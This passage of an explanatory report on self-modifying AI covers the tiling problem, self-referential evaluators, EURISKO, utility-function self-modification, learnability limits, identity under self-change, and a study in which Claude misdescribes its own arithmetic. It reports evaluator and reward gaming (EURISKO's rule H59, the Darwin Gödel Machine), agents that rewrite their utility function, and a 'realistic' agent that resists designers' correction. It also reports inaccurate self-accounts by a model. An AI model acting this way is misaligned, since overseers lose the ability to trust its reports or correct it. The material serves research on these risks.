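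### Does this matter for systems that don't use proofs?

Current self-modifying agents test their changes instead of proving them safe, so they never encounter the Löbian obstacle. When Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper, he acknowledged that it was very far from how a realistic AI would work.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to chess. A person who can explain how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is still a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But someone who can't explain even that must be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power. In the same way, he argued, people who can't describe how an idealised agent could approve a copy of itself must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He acknowledged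 that he couldn't be certain the analogy holds.

One commenter saw no reason to expect the proof-based model to be more relevant to self-improving AI than any of perhaps 10¹⁰ others. The commenter argued that such an AI might equally resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weighting of positions. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start with some precise model, partly because it lets them state exactly what the model can't do. For instance, the tiling paper's method relies on new information never invalidating a logical proof, although it can lower a probability. He said he would also be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of intrinsic goods.

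Yudkowsky's point about precise models seems right as a defence of early research. The later theorems give it some support, since Demski and colleagues worked on the problem of probabilistic agents that the 2013 paper had left open. But progress has been slow, and twelve years later Demski and colleagues describe even the improved theorems they hope for as "still woefully unrealistic". And a failure in the simple case shows only that sound reasoning doesn't automatically give a system grounds to trust its successors, not that a system which relies on tests will go wrong.

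Yudkowsky also had a more practical reason to be interested in proofs. If each self-modification has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a system has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 modifications safely. Testing each modification on sample problems leaves some such risk every time. A proof has no separate risk at each step if its axioms are true, so the danger lies mainly in the axioms. He therefore thought proofs might suit certain changes, such as those to code that affects how the system represents its goals, at least while they happen in the predictable environment of a computer chip.

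Tests and other automatic checks also have a self-reference problem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed successor. Suppose the present program outputs 0, and a successor is better if it outputs 1. By Kleene's theorem, someone can write a successor that runs the evaluator on its own text, then outputs 0 if it is accepted and 1 if it is rejected. The evaluator is wrong either way because, as in the five-and-ten problem, its verdict helps to determine the fact it is judging. If it accepts the successor, it approves a program that is no better, and if it rejects the successor, it misses an improvement.

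Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof constructs a specific program that defeats the evaluator. They also show that random decisions don't help, even if the evaluator is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

An evaluator that tests a finite list of candidates, each for a limited time, can reliably find a successor that scores better on the limited test, if the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. This could happen at the depot if each edit made SOLVE recognise one more of the ten test parcels by its barcode but misdirect a few ordinary parcels with similar barcodes. Four such edits would each pass the test and together raise SCORE from 6 to 10, while the share of all parcels that reached the right bay fell.

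## What if a system can change the standard that judges its changes?

The barcode edits made SOLVE worse at sorting but didn't change SCORE, so the depot's engineers could still discover the problem by running SCORE on more parcels. If EDIT could also change SCORE, they could not rely on that check. Douglas Lenat had a similar problem in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that wrote and rated its own rules of thumb.

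### EURISKO's ratings

EURISKO looked for new concepts and rules in subjects such as set theory, circuit design and a wargame about spaceship fleets. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), it stored every concept, including every rule, as a unit, a record with named slots. A rule for generalising mathematical concepts could therefore also try to generalise another rule. Lenat saw no need to separate rules about rules from the rest. EURISKO later separated them itself, partly because it detected that such rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. It could also change its own control code, but this always caused bugs, which Lenat attributed to its limited knowledge of programming and learning.

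Lenat was more careful to separate a thing from EURISKO's record of it. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, had two ratings from 0 to 1,000. "Worth" measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it had fallen to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to stop them. "MyWorth" measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO, and it was 400. Similarly, a "Creator" slot would have named the gun's inventor, while "MyCreator" named the person or rule that had produced the unit.

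The ratings sometimes worked as intended. EURISKO once made a variant of a rule called H12 by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The variant registered as potentially relevant much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions.

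H59, one of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, claimed credit for other rules' discoveries and reached a rating of 999. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might write there. He therefore resorted to protected code, which he called a "meta-level", though this leaves open whether every evaluator needs such permanent protection. About four decades later, a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed one of the checks on its work.

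Another rule was that all machine-written rules were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. This rule was also machine-written, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted. Lenat called this lucky, since EURISKO could have deleted many good rules first.

EURISKO also exploited loopholes in the wargame. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 and did no harm. With fleets full of such odd designs, it won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat was happy with these loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn how to build real ships. But he valued EURISKO's internal ratings only as evidence of useful discoveries, and H59 made them useless as evidence.

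But Lenat's own judgment always supplemented the ratings. While working on the wargame, he went through the results each morning, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament win.

### Three ways to value a change

H59 was one rule among many, and it did not plan to corrupt the ratings. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked whether an agent that does plan would choose to replace its own utility function. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses its policy or utility function for the next step. The utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay.

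The answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of a plan. Let uₜ be its utility function at step t, and hₜ everything that has happened up to and including that step. E_old is the expected value if the agent's present policy continues to choose its actions, whatever it installs. E_new is the expected value if each newly installed policy takes over. The three definitions are then

- hedonistic: E_old[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
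- ignorant: E_old[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- realistic: E_new[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a change to itself will alter what it does.

Suppose an agent sorts ten parcels, one per step, and its utility function gives 1 for each parcel that reaches the right bay. It gets 60% of them right, so without discounting it expects 6 units. At the first step it can also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that it would have no reason to prefer any bay, so assume it picks one of ten at random. The original function would give it an expected 0.6 units for the first parcel, which it still sorts as usual, and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9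 for the other nine, or 1.5 in total.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts ten steps at 1 unit each, a total that no way of sorting parcels could beat. The ignorant agent assumes it will go on sorting as before, so the change seems to make no difference and it may replace its function by accident. If either agent replaces its function, the depot can expect only 1.5 correctly sorted parcels. The realistic agent predicts this and keeps its function.

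The parcel sorter works like a hedonistic agent if it uses the new SCORE to evaluate the edit that makes SCORE return 10, and more like an ignorant agent if it uses the old SCORE. The Gödel machine is a realistic agent in this sense, because its target theorem applies the present utility function to everything that would follow from a rewrite.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1. A hedonistic agent would do this, and would then only have to keep anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case, it would care only about its own survival and might be hard to stop, but it might instead not care whether anyone switched it off.

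### What the realistic agent's guarantee covers

The main theorem is that if an agent starts with an optimal policy under the realistic definition, every policy it later installs will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function.

To prove this, suppose the present policy acts optimally, and consider a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a lower expected value than reinstalling the original policy, which would act well in every case. An optimal policy therefore installs only successors that also act optimally, and the same argument applies at the next step. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster, so its designers don't have to penalise self-modification as such.

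Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the definition already takes into account what the designers want. The result therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent must start with an exactly optimal policy and know what each change to itself would do. Its observations and utility must depend only on its actions in the world, not on the changes themselves. The guarantee also covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor may act badly in situations that should never arise.

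The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that reaches it. A realistic chess agent could keep its utility function intact and alter the chess program to report wins. H59 did something similar by changing the record of who had discovered what, so this theorem would not have ruled that out.

A realistic agent also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct that function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what they want, the agent has a reason to stop that learning. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions if these lower its expected utility, even though it might need them to correct its picture of the world.

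### Agents that are nearly rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. They consider an ε-optimiser, whose choice has an expected discounted utility at most ε below the best available. Such an agent can change itself into something much worse. Its expected loss of utility from step t onwards is at most

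min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)),

and in the worst case it comes close to this. The second term is everything the agent could lose, because 1 unit at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ) after discounting.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts later losses. Viewed from step 1, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ, so a large later loss can still fall within the agent's margin of error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10 units. Its loss is limited to 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 at step 45.

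Tětek and colleagues construct a case that nearly reaches the limit. Each policy in a long chain installs the next, and all of them act perfectly up to a certain step and then badly forever. With the numbers above, the agent gets full utility for 44 steps and none afterwards. Discounted to step 1, the total loss is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097 units, which is less than ε.

The agent has therefore made almost no mistake by its own standard. But Tětek and colleagues think it likely that its designers care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable. In that case, the agent's self-modifications would be a serious problem.

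Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an ε-optimiser that can't modify itself, whose loss stays within ε. The contrast depends on this second agent making a new, nearly optimal choice at every step. A fixed policy can also vary with time, and one with an instruction to act badly from step 45 would lose just as much. So the danger seems to come from replacing a procedure that keeps making good choices with one that might not, and self-modification is one way this can happen.

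Other imperfections don't build up from one version of the agent to the next. If the agent always makes the best choice by its own standards, but its utility function, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong, it still won't install a successor that it expects to do worse. For instance, if its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is a fraction 2ε of the maximum.

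A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose an agent can run a conveyor belt in two ways and believes that each has a 1% chance per step of breaking it permanently. One way actually has a 2% chance and the other is completely safe. Because the agent believes they are equally risky, it may choose the riskier one. If γ is 0.99 and each step with a working belt is worth 1 unit, it can then expect about 33 units instead of 100. The agent loses two thirds of the total because its estimates were each off by one percentage point, even though it never modified itself.

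These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. Their model also gives people no way to correct the agent. But it shows that a small error in how an agent chooses is enough to break the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues proved.

### Keeping the evaluator but losing the ability to learn

A realistic agent that stops trying unfamiliar actions keeps its original utility function, but it may no longer be able to learn which actions have high utility. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a related problem in systems that learn from examples. A change that raises such a system's current utility can also destroy the conditions it needs to learn reliably, a conflict they call the utility-learning tension.

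Suppose every parcel above a certain weight belongs in the freight bay, and SOLVE has to learn the cut-off from 100 parcels that the depot's staff have labelled "freight" or "regional". The staff got five isolated labels wrong, so with the right cut-off SOLVE matches 95 of the 100 labels. EDIT then allows SOLVE to use several cut-offs, so that the two bays can alternate along the weight scale. Matching each wrong label takes two extra cut-offs, one on either side, so with 11 cut-offs SOLVE matches all 100 labels.

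The score has risen from 95 to 100, but SOLVE now sends new parcels to the wrong bay if they weigh about the same as a mislabelled one. A larger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 parcels and 50 isolated wrong labels, EDIT would allow 101 cut-offs, and roughly one new parcel in 20 would still go to the wrong bay. With a single cut-off, SOLVE's errors would have become rarer as the sample grew.

Wang and colleagues measure the flexibility of a set of possible rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of labels. A single cut-off has a VC dimension of 1 because it can put any one parcel in either bay, but it can't send the lighter of two parcels to freight and the heavier one to a regional bay. A set of rules with up to k cut-offs has a VC dimension of k.

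If the VC dimension is some finite number K, learning theory provides a guarantee that holds whatever kinds of parcels arrive. With probability 1−δ, the learner's error will be within ε of that of the best rule in the set, provided it has roughly (K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H) ≤ K < ∞,

where H ranges over every set of rules that the system could reach through its own changes, and "sup" is the smallest number that none of their VC dimensions exceeds. It isn't enough for each set to have a finite VC dimension. At the depot these dimensions are 1, 11 and 101, but EDIT can always add more cut-offs, so no single sample size is large enough for every version of SOLVE. A better training method can't restore the guarantee either, because it doesn't change the set of rules.

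The condition assumes a computer without a fixed limit on its memory. Suppose EDIT saves space by storing the cut-off in one byte, which can hold only 256 values. The score may stay the same at first, and the VC dimension is still 1. But if the right cut-off later moves far outside the range of those values, SOLVE can't learn it, however many examples it gets. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners with a fixed number of memory states.

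The theorems in which a utility-maximising system always makes such changes assume that its utility function directly rewards a higher VC dimension, which almost guarantees the result. The cut-offs example suggests that rewarding the system for matching the labels can be enough to cause these changes if wrong labels keep arriving and nothing limits the number of cut-offs.

Wang and colleagues propose an evaluator that accepts a change only if the VC dimension stays within a cap and the error on a separate validation sample falls by at least 2ε_V + τ. The cap may rise as the system gets more training data. ε_V is the largest likely gap between the error on the validation sample and the true error, and it is doubled because the measured errors of the old and new versions could both be off. Every change that passes then very probably reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts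 at 40%, can't fall below 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a system with these requirements reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that could expand without limit. It is less clear how much this matters for modern neural networks, because they often generalise well with far more parameters than such guarantees would allow. The guarantee has to hold for every possible kind of data, so a system can lose it and still learn well from the data it gets. Wang and colleagues reply that a single large network may generalise, but that the risk builds up over hundreds of expansions. That is plausible, but a small difference in test loss is weak evidence for it.

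Corrupting the evaluator and losing the ability to learn require different checks. A saved copy of the old SCORE would expose an edit that makes SCORE return 10. It wouldn't reveal the problem with the extra cut-offs, because SOLVE does match all 100 labels. To find that problem, the engineers would need to test SOLVE on new, correctly labelled parcels. Protected code like Lenat's could keep EDIT from rewriting SCORE, but it wouldn't limit the number of cut-offs. A cap on the VC dimension would not have stopped H59 from adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

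## Must some part of the system stay fixed?

Lenat chose to prevent EURISKO's rules from changing some of its code. Several writers argue that every self-modifying system has a fixed part like this, whether or not its designers provide one, because something must stay unchanged to carry out a change. At the depot, a fixed evaluator would be much more useful to the engineers than a fixed processor.

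### Hofstadter's inviolate level

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a well-known version of the argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). A Rutgers course handout, *Lecture 6 Quotes*, collects the main passages. One example is M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which a left hand and a right hand draw each other. Inside the picture neither hand comes first, but Escher drew both, and neither can draw Escher. Hofstadter thought minds were similar. People change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, in a tangle of levels. The tangle rests on neurons, which he called the "inviolate substrate", and nobody can think their neurons into working differently. He made the same point about Lisp programs that rewrite themselves, since the interpreter processes these changes only as changes to data.

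A fixed bottom level also stops a regress. If a machine needed a rule that allowed it to apply its rules, it would need another rule that allowed it to apply that one, and it could never start. Hofstadter answers that the lowest-level rules are built into the hardware and "run without permission".

This seems right about the laws of physics, but above them, which level is inviolate depends on what the system can reach. For a 3-Lisp program, it is the built-in interpreter. But a program that can write to the right file on the disk could replace the interpreter, and the new one would run at the next start. Neurons can also be changed to some extent, since learning alters the connections between them.

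A fixed bottom level also allows almost anything above it. The depot's processor works the same way whether SCORE counts parcels or just returns 10. So Hofstadter's argument gives the engineers a fixed level, but no reason to think it includes anything they want to protect.

### Perrier's operators

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a change counts as a modification of the same system only if some structure stays unmodified during the change. He calls this structure a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Ordinary software has its supplement outside the program, for instance in the records that show which version came from which. A strongly self-modifying system might alter the tests that it and others use to recognise it as the same system.

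Perrier represents a system's configuration as a weighted combination of possible states. Suppose the depot runs several copies of the parcel sorter, of which *a* have a threshold of 20 kg in rule 7 and *b* have a threshold of 30 kg. The configuration is then (a, b), and three operators act on it:

- The update operator U changes the configuration.
- The difference operator D tells the parts apart by multiplying each by its own label. Here the labels are 1 and 2, so D turns (a, b) into (a, 2b).
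- The self-representation operator R produces the system's description of itself. It consists of sums and products of D and of operators that U doesn't affect.

Two operators commute if they give the same result in either order. Tripling the number of 20 kg copies commutes with D, because (a, b) becomes (3a, 2b) either way. Now let U switch every copy to the other threshold. As matrices, with the operator on the right acting first,

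```
U = | 0  1 |      D = | 1  0 |
    | 1  0 |          | 0  2 |

UD = | 0  2 |     DU = | 0  1 |
     | 1  0 |          | 2  0 |
```

Suppose there is one copy with a threshold of 20 kg, so the configuration is (1, 0). Applying D and then U gives (0, 1), but applying U and then D gives (0, 2). The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU measures this difference and is zero only if the order doesn't matter.

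Perrier's main theorem is that the commutator of U and R has the form

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …,

where the A's and B's depend on how R is built from D. If U and D commute, every term is zero, so U and R commute too. If they don't, the failure generally spreads to R. For instance, if R = D², then

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D],

which is not zero for the matrices above. The exceptions are cases where the terms cancel. If R = D² − 3D, both thresholds get the value −2, since 1 − 3 = 4 − 6 = −2. This R commutes with U, but only because it no longer distinguishes between the two thresholds.

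Perrier applies the theorem to systems he calls class A, which can change both their features and the apparatus that tells those features apart. Such a system's self-model identifies each feature by the contrasts this apparatus draws. Perrier argues that the system faces a dilemma. If the update can't reach the supplement, the modification isn't fully self-directed. If the update can reach it, the supplement may change, and then it can no longer secure the system's identity.

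### What the commutator shows

The commutator is a poor test of whether a system has changed its discriminating apparatus. In the example, U altered only a threshold in SOLVE and the labels stayed at 1 and 2, yet U and D failed to commute. If every state has its own label, any update that changes the state fails to commute with D. Coarser labels would let more updates commute, but an ordinary edit that moved the system from one label to another would still look like a change to the apparatus.

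A non-zero commutator shows that order matters. If EDIT describes the threshold in NOTES before changing the threshold, NOTES will be out of date, but it will be accurate if EDIT makes the change first. This can cause errors, but it doesn't make the system unstable or unsafe, and EDIT could avoid the errors by revising NOTES after each change.

The mathematics also doesn't exclude a stable identity. Perrier represents a criterion of identity by a projector, an operator that keeps one part of the configuration and sets the rest to zero. The system's identity is unconditional if some projector, other than those that keep everything or nothing, commutes with U, D and R. Such a projector automatically commutes with [U, D] as well, though Perrier presents this as a further restriction. If a projector P commutes with U and D, then PUD = UPD = UDP, and the same goes for DU, so P commutes with UD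 − DU, which is [U, D].

Such projectors can exist even when U and D don't commute. Suppose the depot also has *c* copies with a threshold of 40 kg and the label 3, which U leaves unchanged. The projector that keeps c and sets a and b to zero commutes with U, with D and with every R built from D alone. By Perrier's definition, this system has an unconditional identity, although U still disturbs the description of the other copies. His result therefore limits which structures can persist but doesn't rule out all of them.

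Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that gamed one of its checks, belongs to Perrier's class A depends on what D stands for. Perrier listed it as a concrete instance of the class in an earlier version of his paper. The agent rewrites its own code, but as Koch points out, the criteria for selecting among its versions come from outside. If D stands for those criteria, the agent can't change D and doesn't meet the definition. If D stands for some test in the agent's own code, the agent might meet the definition, but Perrier had described the case in terms of benchmarks. In the newer version, he says only that the agent approaches class A, which is more consistent.

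### The comparison with the liar

Perrier also argues that class A systems reproduce the paradox of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", on a larger scale. Let T be the operator that picks out what "this sentence" refers to, and P the projector onto the liar sentence. If T and P commute, T turns the sentence into a multiple of itself, and on the intended reading into exactly itself. The sentence then asserts its own falsity, so it is true if and only if it is false. In a class A system, R is supposed to act as T, while D keeps the description separate from the thing described. Perrier concludes that this separation can collapse when U alters D.

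One problem with the comparison is that the liar paradox arises when a commutator is zero, whereas Perrier represents a class A change by a nonzero commutator. The commutators also involve different pairs of operators. The comparison requires a change to D to make R commute with the projectors onto the system's features, but the theorem is about whether R commutes with U. An R built from D alone already commutes with the projectors that make up D, so by the standard of the comparison, its description would have collapsed into its object before the system modified anything.

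Self-reference also isn't enough for a paradox. "This sentence is in English" refers to itself and is true. Perrier accepts that the liar sentence is contradictory only because it asserts its own falsity. An outdated NOTES file contains no such claim, only ordinary errors that EDIT can correct.

### Fixed during a change or fixed throughout

The argument that modification needs something unmodified combines two claims. The first, that every change leaves something fixed while it happens, is plausible. But it doesn't imply the second, that one thing stays fixed through all changes, because different things can stay fixed at different times.

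Suppose a system has two modules, A and B, which rewrite each other on alternate days.

| Day | Module that runs and stays fixed | Module it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, version 1 | B, version 1, with version 2 |
| 2 | B, version 2 | A, version 1, with version 2 |
| 3 | A, version 2 | B, version 2, with version 3 |

One of the two modules stays fixed during each change, but by the end of day 2 both originals have been replaced. The theoretical program that simulates itself before editing replaces its kernel in a similar way, by starting the new kernel before overwriting the old one.

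Even the schedule that decides which module runs each day can change, because each module could end its day by scheduling the other. The schedule would then be part of the code that the modules rewrite. The processor does stay the same, as Hofstadter's argument implies. For the process to continue, each new module must also be able to rewrite the other. Successive versions have to share this ability, though no particular piece of code has to survive. Nothing guarantees that they will share it, and the process stops if B writes a version of A that can't edit.

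Whether something stays fixed during a change also depends on what counts as one change. In the depot's six-step patch, the routine for finding lines stayed fixed during each step that relied on it, but not during the patch as a whole. The patch failed because its author needed the routine to stay fixed for all six steps.

In Koch's account, some criterion must stay fixed while a system judges a change, but a later change can modify that criterion. Perrier seems to accept something similar, since he says the next modification may affect whatever secured the system's identity during this one. This weakens his dilemma, because a later update can modify a supplement that an earlier one could not.

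Keeping a module fixed only temporarily gives much weaker protection, however. Suppose each module contains a list of the right bays for ten test parcels, and installs a new version of the other module only if the new version's list matches its own on at least nine parcels. Every new version passes a check by a module that is fixed at the time. But each change can alter one more answer, so after ten days the newest list could differ from the original on all ten parcels.

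### A constitution that amends its own amendment clause

In that example, every version approved the next one, but the first would have rejected the last. So is the last version a valid successor? Lawyers have a similar question about constitutions, because a clause that specifies how to amend a constitution can also apply to itself. The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross argued in 1969 that such self-amendment is contradictory. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out a simplified version of the argument. Suppose three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, and the states want to replace this requirement with a national referendum. The reasoning would be:

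1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the new amendment clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if it wins a referendum.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, which it is supposed to follow from. Ross concluded that a clause can't lawfully replace itself with an inconsistent one.

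Suber ultimately rejects several attempts to solve the puzzle by referring to time. The obvious one is to say that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Suber answers on Ross's behalf that the new clause gets its authority from the old one through this inference, and that a valid inference can't have a conclusion that contradicts its premises, even if the clauses are in force at different times.

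For a program, the reply about time seems good enough. The old SCORE can select on Monday which SCORE will run on Tuesday, and the new SCORE can select on Tuesday which SCORE will run on Wednesday, without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if the old rule applies to every future change, and a programmer doesn't have to write it that way. The new SCORE also doesn't need a valid inference to run, since the machine executes whatever code is in the right place.

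But the question of what makes the successor legitimate remains. Ross's solution was the legal counterpart of a permanently fixed part, which Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, calls an "invisible, immutable amendment clause". Suber argues instead that law is whatever people accept as law. He points out that 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and that no court had ever struck down such an amendment for any reason. So in practice courts have tolerated the paradox, if there is one.

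The old and new rules can also set different points at which a successor becomes valid. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required unanimous consent for changes, but the constitution that replaced them required only nine states to ratify it. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* cites the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell, who argued that the new constitution was not established until ratification became unanimous, two years after the ninth state ratified it. During those two years, much like the edit that makes SCORE return 10, the new constitution was valid by its own standard but not by the old one.

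Acceptance can settle which constitution is in force, because a law's validity depends at least partly on what people treat as valid, but it can't make SCORE a good evaluator. If all the depot's engineers accepted a SCORE that always returned 10, parcels would still go to the wrong bays. The history of a change doesn't show that the new SCORE is good either, since the old one could have approved a bad replacement by mistake.

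Suber borrows another distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between a self-embracing power, which can irrevocably limit or abolish itself, and a continuing power, which can do anything except that. EDIT has a self-embracing power if it can delete its own ability to edit, because it couldn't then restore that ability. To give EDIT a continuing power, the engineers would need to prevent it from changing at least that ability, which is one use of protected code.

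### Koch's three difficulties

Koch divides a system into rules, modification mechanisms and evaluation criteria, and identifies three difficulties that arise when the mechanisms and criteria also change. One is viability, or whether the system keeps working. A bad change to the modifier can damage the system's ability to notice and repair later mistakes, as well as the kind of single skill that a bad sorting rule would damage. In the line-counting error, for example, the new EDIT couldn't correctly undo the patch that had produced it.

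Koch mentions three kinds of precaution. Static analysis examines a change without running it, a sandbox runs it in isolation, and a predictive model forecasts its effects. How well these precautions work depends on how accurate the model is, what the engineers count as part of the system, and what criterion they use to judge the test. A sandbox would reveal the endless logging almost immediately, but it would not expose a corrupted SCORE if the engineers judged the test by the number SCORE returned.

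The second difficulty, which Koch calls the evaluative lock, concerns changes to the criterion itself. If the old criterion approves its replacement, the revision is still valid only by the old standard. If some other criterion approves it, someone has to specify that criterion and explain how it relates to the old one. Koch describes three ways in which a criterion might nevertheless change:

- The environment may gradually alter it without anyone deciding that it should.
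- An agent may commit itself to an experience that will change its preferences in ways it can't foresee.
- An artificial system may try out a new criterion on a copy and then judge the results by its existing one.

The depot could use the third method by running a copy of the sorter with a new SCORE for a week and counting misdirected parcels. This tests whether the new SCORE improves sorting by the engineers' existing standard. If the new SCORE gave more weight to speed, the test couldn't establish whether speed *should* matter more. All three of Koch's methods have this limit, because any judgement of the change relies on some standard. That standard only has to stay fixed during the judgement, so the lock doesn't prove that a system needs one permanent criterion.

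The third difficulty is identity. If only the sorting rules change, we can say the system is the same because its modifier and evaluator are the same. Koch asks what must stay the same for two successive organisations to count as one system if the modifier and evaluator change too. In the example with two modules, none of the original code is left after two days. But an unbroken series of changes connects the versions, and they may all still sort parcels.

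An unbroken history isn't enough to identify a unique successor, because software is easy to copy. If the depot copies the sorter and the two copies modify themselves differently, both are equally connected to the original. Perrier notes that several descendants may then satisfy the same criterion of identity, so only a rule from outside the system can decide between them. For example, the engineers could decide that the copy at the original depot inherits the old sorter's permissions. That would settle which copy may send parcels to the bays, but it wouldn't show that this copy still sorts them correctly.

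## Do language models know the structure they would modify?

A modifier that starts from a false self-description changes the wrong thing, as EDIT did when it lowered the threshold in rule 7. In many current agents, the modifier is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, correspond to the stored program, and its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, correspond to the running process. If we ask such a model how it works, it will usually give a fluent answer, which may be as wrong as NOTES.

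### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude does such sums along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other working out its last digit.

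The researchers found these paths by training a second network to imitate the calculations inside Claude. The imitation is easier to study because it consists of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, they could calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. To learn what the arithmetic features stood for, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

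For 36 + 59, a feature on one path for "about 36 plus about 60" activated another for totals near 92. On the other path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activated one for totals that end in 5, and together these point to 95.

An imitation can reach the right answer by a different method than the original, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts without an explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. To predict the year of publication, 1995, Claude had to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

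Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts. So Claude may also be doing something the researchers missed. But they found the same features active in the conversation where Claude claimed to have carried the 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such hints and developed its own method. If so, its explanation describes how people add, and it might give the same explanation whatever happened inside it. An agent that relied on this explanation to correct wrong last digits would look for a fault in a carrying step that, as far as the researchers could tell, doesn't exist.

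Claude's accounts of its own work are sometimes right. When Claude wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, so it seems to have taken the step it described. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of the calculation it claimed to have done. When they added a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. An agent that had only the written steps would find it hard to tell these cases apart.

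People make similar mistakes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Four abilities

To say that a model "knows how it works" could mean at least four things. In the case of 36 + 59, the model might be able to:

- predict its own behaviour, for instance that it will answer 95
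- detect an internal state, for instance that it is currently representing a number near 92
- describe the mechanism, which here means the two paths
- know which edit would change the mechanism, for instance which weights to alter so that it gets a certain last digit right without spoiling other sums

A system can predict or produce the right output without knowing how that output is computed. EDIT could have predicted from past results that SCORE would return 6 and still have believed the claim in NOTES about rule 7. Similarly, Claude gave the correct sum but misdescribed how it had computed it.

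### Predicting one's own behaviour

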